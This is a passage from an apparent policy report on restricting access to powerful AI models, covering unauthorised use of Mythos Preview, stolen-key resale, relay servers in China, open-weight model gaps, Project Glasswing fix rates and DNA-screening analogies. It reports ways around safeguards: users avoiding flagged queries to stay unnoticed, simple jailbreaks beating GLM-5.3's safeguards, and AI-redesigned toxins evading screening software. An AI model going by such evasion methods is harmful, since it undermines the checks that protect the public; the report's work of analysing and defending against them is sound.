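| Anthropic's strongest models on its own API | Prompts and outputs | 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Anthropic, unless the customer has another arrangement |
| OpenAI's models on its own API | Prompts, replies and classifier results | Up to 30 days by default | OpenAI |

Thirty days has become the usual period for the strongest models, but the logs sit with different companies, even for the same model.

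The platforms also mean different things by regional limits. Google stores its logs in the region the customer chooses, which protects data but does not restrict who may use a model. Anthropic, by contrast, does not sell in China, and since September 2025 it has refused any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). OpenAI warns that using or reselling its API from an unsupported country may lead to suspension.

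An ownership rule works only if the company selling access checks who owns the customer. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes allegations that Chinese companies, including Ant Financial and ByteDance, reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

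The developer's rules reach end users mostly through contracts. On Google Cloud, someone authorised to bind the customer's organisation must accept, once per project, the safety terms for the strongest of other developers' models. Anthropic's commercial terms normally apply to its models as well. The dental software company would accept both sets of terms without the receptionist seeing either.

### The Mythos Preview incident

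Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to members of Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models for contract evaluation work.

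The group met to look for information about unreleased models. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the members wanted to play with Mythos rather than cause damage. They built simple websites and avoided questions about hacking so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source claimed they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

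The access became public because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, two weeks after the access began. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond a contractor's environment or affected its own core systems. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, three people were involved and Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April.

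None of these accounts mentions the group's activity setting off an alarm at Anthropic before Bloomberg's enquiry. That is unsurprising if the group built only websites, because a classifier that looks for dangerous requests is not designed to flag harmless ones from an unauthorised user. To catch such a user, Anthropic needed to check who was using the model. However, the claim that the group did no harm comes from its own side, and outsiders cannot verify it.

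The restriction had meanwhile kept out some people with a good reason to use the model. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out that CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, was not in Glasswing.

### Forty organisations with a 1% risk

Glasswing began with about a dozen named partners and around 40 other organisations. If each of the 40 independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one such leak in a year would be about 33% (1 − 0.99^40). With 200 organisations, roughly the number that had joined by June, it would be about 87%. To bring it down to 5%, each of the 200 would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,900.

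Leaks are independent if a leak at one organisation makes a leak at another no more likely, but real organisations share suppliers. Suppose all 40 organisations use the same login service, which has a 1% chance of failing each year and is the only possible cause of a leak. The chance of any leak in a year is then 1%, compared with 33% if each organisation had an independent 1% chance, but a failure exposes all 40 at once. The average number of leaks is 0.4 a year in both cases. If a single leak is enough to do the damage, the shared service is safer. If the damage grows with the number of stolen accounts, the shared service is no safer on average, and its worst years are much worse.

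A breach at one supplier can also make breaches more likely elsewhere, even at organisations that have never dealt with that supplier. The Mythos group used details exposed in an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers.

The calculation also gives every organisation the same risk. If one had a 20% chance of a leak and the other 39 had 0.5% each, the chance of at least one leak would be 34%, almost the same as before. Removing the weakest organisation would cut that to 18%, so the developer would gain a great deal from identifying it.

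Counting organisations may understate the risk of a leak. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that thousands of people probably had access to the model across the approved companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". A count of approved partners also leaves out the developer's own contractors, and the Mythos group got in through a contractor's environment. At a 33% yearly risk, the chance of a leak on any given day is about 1 in 900. A leak on the first day suggests that the real risk was a good deal higher, although one incident cannot show by how much.

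### Storm-2139 and the trade in stolen keys

Thieves can get access that no one approved by using a legitimate customer's account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members used credentials customers had left exposed online to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, then altered what the services would do and resold the access. Some members wrote the tools, others supplied them at various prices, and buyers used them to make prohibited images, many of them nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

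The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on laws against computer fraud, the circumvention of copyright protection, trademark misuse and racketeering, and seeks damages and an injunction. It alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, and that some also had stolen credentials for other companies' AI services.

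Three of the seven people accused only of using the network did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. A content filter would have found little to flag in their use, as with the Mythos group.

Microsoft considers the case a strong deterrent. After the seizure, members of the network blamed one another, and some posted personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. This is good evidence that the lawsuit disrupted the network, but other sellers have stayed in business. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a site that sold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official prices.

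The supply of stolen logins is large. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed one collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released in August 2026. It contained thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI providers and dozens of working API keys. A session token keeps someone signed in after they have entered their password. A thief who copies it can skip the login, so a strong password or a second login step offers little protection. This collection is only one of many, and the figures don't show how many of the tokens were used to reach an AI model.

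### Resale into blocked countries

Many people buy unauthorised access for ordinary reasons. Qian describes a market in China that serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who pay in local currency for access to Claude at as little as 10% of the official price. The resellers run what they call transfer stations, which are servers outside China that accept a customer's request, send it to Anthropic from an account that looks legitimate, and pass back the answer. Anthropic sees the server's location, not the customer's. Qian hints that this traffic may help explain why Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026.

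In this trade, some businesses supply accounts, others run the servers, and smaller sellers buy access wholesale and resell it. Few take part in more than one or two of these stages, according to Qian, so closing one account or server leaves the rest in place.

Estimates of the market's size vary. The summary of *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of over 10,800, which may count something different from the 80,000 in the headline. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building as saying that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in the business.

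Operators sometimes supply the access without knowing it. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation which found that resellers also send their customers' requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots. A shop whose website chatbot answers delivery questions might end up paying for a stranger's programming work.

Buyers can't be sure what they are getting either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unauthorised services used in 187 academic papers. Fifteen had operators whose identity was unclear, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the end of the study.

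The researchers then tested three of the services in detail. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three. They also tested 24 combinations of service and model by comparing the style of the answers with that of known models, and 11 failed. The test is probabilistic, and a failure doesn't prove the seller meant to deceive. But a university team that measured a model's safety through such a service might publish results about a different model.

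Buyers also give up their privacy. A transfer station can store every prompt and answer, and some Chinese developers believe that resellers profit mainly from selling these records, though Qian could not verify this. Anthropic says that Chinese AI companies exposed sensitive military and government data when they passed their customers' prompts to Claude, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

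Reselling is not suspicious in itself. Zhang and colleagues exclude cloud platforms such as Azure and routing services such as OpenRouter from their list because they disclose where they send requests. If a developer can see who the reseller is and where the traffic goes, it at least has someone to contact when a problem appears.

### Contracts, identifiers and gateways

A developer can require each operator to impose the same rules on its customers, who must then impose them on their own. This costs little and gives every company in the chain a clear reason to close an account. It works best with companies that have a reputation and assets to lose. Another clause would make no difference to a transfer station, whose business already breaks the developer's terms.

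Mandatory end-user codes would be more useful. In the dental example, the developer could block only the receptionist and see that all ten questions came from one person, which is much more worrying than ten questions from ten people. But a dishonest operator could invent a new code for every request. An app that works without an account may also be unable to reliably recognise a returning user, so the rule might push operators to collect personal details they do not currently need.

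Large operators can also control their own staff's access through a gateway. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe the one they built at PayPal, which connects more than 12,000 developers to over 100 models. Each employee or internal application signs in with a PayPal credential. The gateway checks whether that person or application may use the model, adds the AI company's key and sends the request. Employees never receive the key, so they can't leave it in a public file or take it to another job. PayPal can also trace each request. If the access check stops working, the gateway rejects requests. For sensitive uses, it can also remove personal and payment data from prompts before they leave the company.

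In a benchmark, the gateway typically added four milliseconds to a request, so speed is not a serious objection. Cost is a bigger one, because a company with ten employees can't build a gateway and would have to buy one, which adds another company to the chain. A gateway also puts many keys and permissions in one place, so a break-in there could be worse than the loss of a single key. PayPal learns more about its users through the gateway, but the developer still sees only PayPal unless PayPal passes on a warning.

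### Shared reports, liability and shorter chains

Companies could share reports of abuse. If one cloud company closed an account for fraud, the others could look more closely at the same customer. But where misuse is rare, nearly all of a classifier's flags are false alarms, and a company that was wrongly flagged once might be shut out everywhere. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing only cases that a person has confirmed, and the customer should be able to see the report and challenge it.

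Liability would give companies a financial reason to prevent harm. A sensible rule would place the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. An operator that leaves its key in a public file would pay for the harm a thief does with it, and a developer would pay if its classifier missed an obvious attack. Responsibility is harder to divide in real cases such as the Mythos incident, where the worker, the contractor and Anthropic might each blame the others. Small operators might also be unable to pay damages or buy insurance, which would favour large ones.

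Courts can't easily collect damages from an anonymous reseller, so governments would have to pursue the trade in other ways. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argues that the US government already has the tools to go after resellers. Tools that reach payment companies and servers outside China would probably work better than those that depend on Chinese cooperation. Unregistered AI services are illegal in China, but Qian writes that most transfer stations go unpunished and that the Chinese government has little interest in stopping Chinese programmers from using American models.

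Tighter identity checks also have side effects. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that account sellers responded partly by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass these checks for them. Criminals could reuse those people's identities for loans or bank accounts.

A developer could instead deal with fewer companies. In the earlier calculation, cutting the number of organisations from 40 to 10 reduces the yearly chance of a leak from 33% to about 10%. For a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview, that may be worth losing 30 defenders for a few months. For ordinary models it would not be worth it, because a small hospital that relies on a security company to use a model on its behalf would lose access when that company did.

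### Confidentiality and competition

Nearly all of these remedies work by sending more information up the chain, and many customers have promised not to do that. A drug company, for instance, may hold safety reports that only certain staff are allowed to read. Businesses told Anthropic that if they add another company that handles their data, they may have to notify all their customers and change the contracts. The dental software company would have to do this for 600 practices, which also have duties to their patients.

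Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards avoid part of the problem by sending alerts, including alerts about signs of stolen credentials, down the chain to the customer. Anthropic designed the safeguards to work the same way whether the customer buys Claude from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It is also working to extend them to other companies' products, where the operator and its business customers would have to agree on who receives an alert and who must act on it.

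Operators also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Developers sell their own apps, so an operator may be buying its model from a competitor. The developer could learn how many users the dental software has, how often they return and which features they use most, even if codes replace every name. It could then use this information to decide which product to copy next. Cloud companies that sell their own models alongside someone else's are in a similar position. Google promises not to train any model on its abuse-monitoring logs, but that promise does not by itself rule out every other commercial use of the information in them.

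Competition law may also limit how far rivals can cooperate. A shared list of confirmed fraudsters is easy to defend, but an agreement among the largest developers about which resellers to supply could look like an attempt to control the market. An independent body could hold the reports and release only what a company needs to assess a particular account. It would have to strictly limit access to its records, because they would show which customers' accounts thieves had used.

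## What control achieves when similar models are available elsewhere

If Anthropic refuses someone access to Mythos 5.2, they can download an open-weight model the same afternoon. If that model does the job equally well, the refusal protects nobody, and the access rules still take honest applicants time and effort to meet. Controls on a hosted model are worth having only to the extent that no equal substitute is freely available (premise 5).

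### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other available means. The same comparison works for restrictions. Suppose a restricted model can write working attacks on 30 of 100 known software flaws, and the best downloadable model can do so for 25 of those 30. The restriction can prevent attacks on five flaws at most. Once a downloadable model can attack all 30, the restriction prevents none of these attacks, but defenders still have to wait for approval to use the restricted model.

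How much control achieves also depends on the user's skill. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos could find more flaws from a weaker prompt than earlier models, which needed detailed instructions. An expert might therefore lose little by being refused Mythos, while a beginner would lose a lot. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that some criminals may prefer a weaker model that they can run without anyone watching, such as an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026.

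Marginal risk can mislead when releases come in small steps. If each of ten models increases an attacker's ability by 10% over the previous one, every release looks minor, but together they multiply that ability by about 2.6. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with what was available a year or two earlier.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to a May estimate by the research group Epoch AI. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at around three months in October 2025, so by this measure it had not narrowed. The real gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private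 ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, less than seven weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth. A company that wants help writing software can substitute them for Anthropic's models, even if it has to use them through a hosting provider.

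None of this establishes how good Kimi K3 is at hacking, because a general index averages many skills, and a model can be close to the best on average but far behind on one of them. Two government bodies have tested hacking separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

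The US government's testing centre, CAISI, got a similar result for hacking. But its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. The latest measurement, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, dates from October.

| Source | Skill | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
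| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Price matters as well as these gaps in ability. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the cheaper model for the same money, although repetition won't help with a step the model cannot do at all.

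Z.ai deliberately narrowed the gap in dangerous capabilities with GLM-5.3. It trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open models are dangerous. Still, the results are awkward for Anthropic too, because they mean that restricting Mythos Preview had delayed access to similar capabilities by less than five months.

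The gap may have changed again since October. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) noted early signs that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models.

### Repeating the Amazon result

In June, while Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic tested marginal risk in practice by giving other models the tasks from Amazon's report of a bypass. Weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could also write the one exploit demonstrated in the report.

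If the comparison was fair, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Blocking it also achieved almost nothing against those particular flaws, because Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. Anthropic blocked such requests to keep a wide safety margin.

The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic wanted its model back on sale and did not publish the prompts it used. Repeating a known result is also easier than getting it the first time, because a tester who knows where a flaw is can point the model at the right few lines, while an attacker may have to search a million. Anthropic does not explain in its account how much guidance it gave each model.

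Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using such models. Aisle, a security company, claimed that its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests, but it has a product to sell. It also claimed that small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, which does not show that the models would have found them. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, told Insurance Journal that Mythos scans large amounts of code much faster and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms.

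Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that these arguments often treat as one. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it. So in the spring of 2026, restrictions withheld something scarce when they covered writing exploits, but mostly not when they covered finding flaws. Anthropic made the same distinction in its September rules for Fable 5.1.

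### The head start

The usual reply is that a temporary lead is still useful. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Restricting access may also lengthen the lead a little, because companies that rely on distillation get fewer of the model's answers to train on.

How much defenders gain from a lead depends on how fast they work. Suppose software makers fix half of their remaining known flaws every six months. After *t* months, they have fixed a share equal to 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/6). A four-month lead would let them fix about 37% of the flaws, and a seven-month lead about 55%.

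This assumes that defenders know about every flaw on the first day. If they discover flaws at a steady rate over the four months, makers will have fixed only about 20% of them by the end. An attacker also needs only one unfixed flaw to get in. If a hospital's booking system has three flaws, each with an independent 37% chance of being fixed, the chance that all three are fixed is only about 5%. Defenders can improve on these odds by starting with the worst flaws.

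A fix also doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions they tried. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Browser makers now send out updates weekly, but many hospitals and factories can't update their equipment that often, so they gain most from fixes that reach them before open-weight models can exploit the delay.

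Z.ai objects that the head start goes to too few people. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. Hugging Face's experience partly supports this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security incident. Yet Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and held back the weights for two weeks. At the assumed rate, makers would fix about 5% of known flaws in that time.

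### What Project Glasswing fixed

Glasswing is the best available test of the head start. Anthropic gave Glasswing's members Mythos Preview in April, and by late August anyone could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, the freely shared code that many other products depend on, and reported flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has counted the results in Anthropic's public ledger. By 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers with no recorded fix. The fix rate was therefore about 4%, far below the 37% in the example.

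Anthropic's own dashboard for the same date is more favourable, with 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that nobody had checked the ledger properly. The table compares the two counts and includes May figures from a copy of the dashboard's text on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists.

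| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed, on Anthropic's dashboard | Fixed, in Anthropic's ledger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | Not counted |
| Early September | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | About 5,090 | 629 | 217 |

Neither percentage is a fair measure of six months' work, because more than half of the reports were added to the ledger after early September. A fairer measure counts only the 1,596 flaws that maintainers knew about by 22 May. If all 629 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers fixed 39% of them in a little over five months, compared with 46% at the rate in the example. The true share is probably well below 39%, since some of the fixes must have been for later reports.

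Most of the delay came before maintainers heard about a flaw. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck. In June, VulnCheck had estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear. Meanwhile, other people were finding some of the same flaws. Maintainers had patched 18 of them before Anthropic's reports arrived, and the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November.

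Anthropic now sends some reports without a human check to maintainers who agree to take them, which shifts the checking to people who may have less time for it. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports and confirmed six as minor flaws. The other nine were still pending.

Large companies seem to have used the head start better. According to an early update from Anthropic, one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The open-source ledger doesn't include this work. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 average. But Glasswing gave its members up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so part of that rise may be due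 to how much searching they could afford, and they might have found many of the same flaws with an older model.

Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that makers fixed the flaws in time. The evidence since GLM-5.3's release is similarly hard to interpret. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. But victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and the developer gets no logs from a private copy.

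Glasswing suggests that open-source projects needed more people to check and repair software more than they needed a longer lead. In the example, extending the lead from four months to five raises the share of flaws fixed from 37% to 44%. Keeping the lead at four months but cutting the time needed to fix half the flaws from six months to four raises the share to 50%. A developer that restricts a model to give defenders time should therefore expect to pay for much of the repair work too.

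### Biology

The head start helps much less where defences take years to build. A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, then given to people one at a time. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed exceptionally fast, took most of a year to be approved. If it took five years to put half of the necessary biological defences in place, less than 5% of them would be in place after a four-month head start.

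There is also less evidence about how far closed models lead in abilities other than hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about those abilities from its hacking tests. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a research organisation, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind closed models on biology tasks and that it refused none of the tasks. Specialised protein models are also freely available as substitutes, and undoing the filtering of viruses from their training data is cheap.

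Some biological defences can be updated quickly. Companies that make DNA to order could add a newly recognised danger to their screening lists within weeks, so giving them early access to a model could help even if similar models become freely available soon afterwards. Delay has some value even if defenders don't use the time. If a freely available model added a small risk of catastrophe every month, delaying its release by four months would avoid four months of that risk.

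One company's access rules protect people only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Vaccines and other slow defences take years to develop. To protect people during that time, every developer near the frontier would have to withhold the same abilities, and one company's rules cannot make the others do that.

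## Controlled access to dangerous capabilities outside AI

DNA manufacturers, nuclear fuel suppliers, satellite companies, the US military and the keepers of genetic databases have all tried to keep a dangerous capability to themselves while letting people use a limited form of it, with very different results. Some got rival suppliers to follow the same rules, which no AI developer can do alone.

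### DNA made to order

Few biologists make long pieces of DNA themselves. They send the DNA sequence they want to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Shevlane cites this as an example of structured access outside AI. Customers can't run the company's machines as they like, so the company can check both the sequence and the buyer before it makes anything.

The checks matter because a virus is little more than genetic code in a protein shell. Researchers built poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, reports that this cost $300,000 and that the equivalent DNA now costs less than $1,000.

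IFP and its partners compared the sale of DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, including the sale of pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A seller can't tell what a buyer plans from an order for pipettes, but can check whether a DNA sequence matches part of the smallpox genome. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

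Companies that sell synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, and the US government first published guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). The largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, which a manufacturer writing in The Scientist calls useful but "largely an honor system" (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Experts estimate that companies still fill about 20% of orders without screening them, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). A company that screens pays for the checks, while the public benefits. The danger can also seem remote because nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon.

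### What tests of DNA screening found

In 2024 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told a US Senate committee about an FBI-approved test. According to Esvelt (2024), the team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped DNA. The consortium replied that the system had worked as intended (Khan and Thorat, 2026, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*). IFP describes the test's method as hotly debated but says that several unpublished studies support the broader finding that screening would not stop a determined buyer.

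A second group of tests examined the screening software by itself. The software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats, so a protein with an unfamiliar sequence but the shape of a known threat might get past it. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* explains how the company's researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign toxins in this way. Most of the redesigned toxins might have evaded the software, but the researchers worked entirely on computers, so they didn't show that the toxins would be poisonous.

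The team worked with screening companies and other specialists for ten months on a fix, and distributed it before publishing *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) in *Science*. The corrected software flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences, according to Khan and Thorat.

In July 2026, much of the same team reported on a harder test, using redesigned sequences cut into short pieces (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two of the four corrected tools still worked well on pieces of only 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. The team also cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may be unable to make a protein that evades the corrected software and still works. They expect this protection to weaken as the design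 tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does, but nobody has such a system ready for use.

The researchers also controlled access to their own results. They did not publish the detailed data, which could help someone evade screening. Other scientists can apply for it through an international biosecurity organisation.

Good software makes no difference at a company that doesn't use it or whose staff ship flagged orders anyway, so these results conflict less than they appear to.

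### Who has to screen

The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system verified by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST will also run mock attacks on the suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

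*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money, so a rule tied to that funding reaches much of the market. But it does not cover private laboratories or suppliers that serve only them. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and bills in both chambers could do so.

The protection that screening gives depends on what an attacker knows. If 80% of companies screen orders, and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones, an attacker who picks a company at random has a 28% chance of success (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If nobody reports the refusals, the attacker can keep trying, and the chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 63% after three companies (1 − 0.72³). An attacker who knows which companies don't screen succeeds at the first attempt.

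In IFP's model, too, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but protection improves quickly above 50% to 60%. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of companies that screen, because attackers would avoid those companies. But the new policy creates a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest laboratories need such a list to follow the rules, so the practical way to reduce the danger is to require every company to screen.

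Other countries' rules are weaker or unfinished. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes voluntary guidance in the United Kingdom and a stalled bill in New Zealand. The European Union is considering mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and may adopt it in 2027. China has no national guidance, although large Chinese manufacturers belong to the consortium and say they screen. American rules can influence foreign companies because US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

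Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, could bypass all of these controls. They are the closest equivalent to open-weight models. Under the new policy, a machine may run a job only if a verified screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule covers only new machines. Many older ones are already in use.

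The comparison with AI is weakest in how requests are checked. A DNA company can take a day to question a customer, and the ordered sequence is evidence that the customer can't easily explain away. A hosted model has to answer within seconds, and the request alone often doesn't show whether the user means harm. DNA also has to be shipped to someone with the skill to use it, whereas a model's answer can be copied and sent to thousands of people at once.

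### Nuclear fuel without enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, and reaching 5% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A country that can enrich its own reactor fuel therefore has much of what it needs to make a bomb.

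Supplier countries try to avoid this by selling finished fuel and withholding the enrichment technology. Some also take back the used fuel, which contains plutonium, another weapons material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's records.

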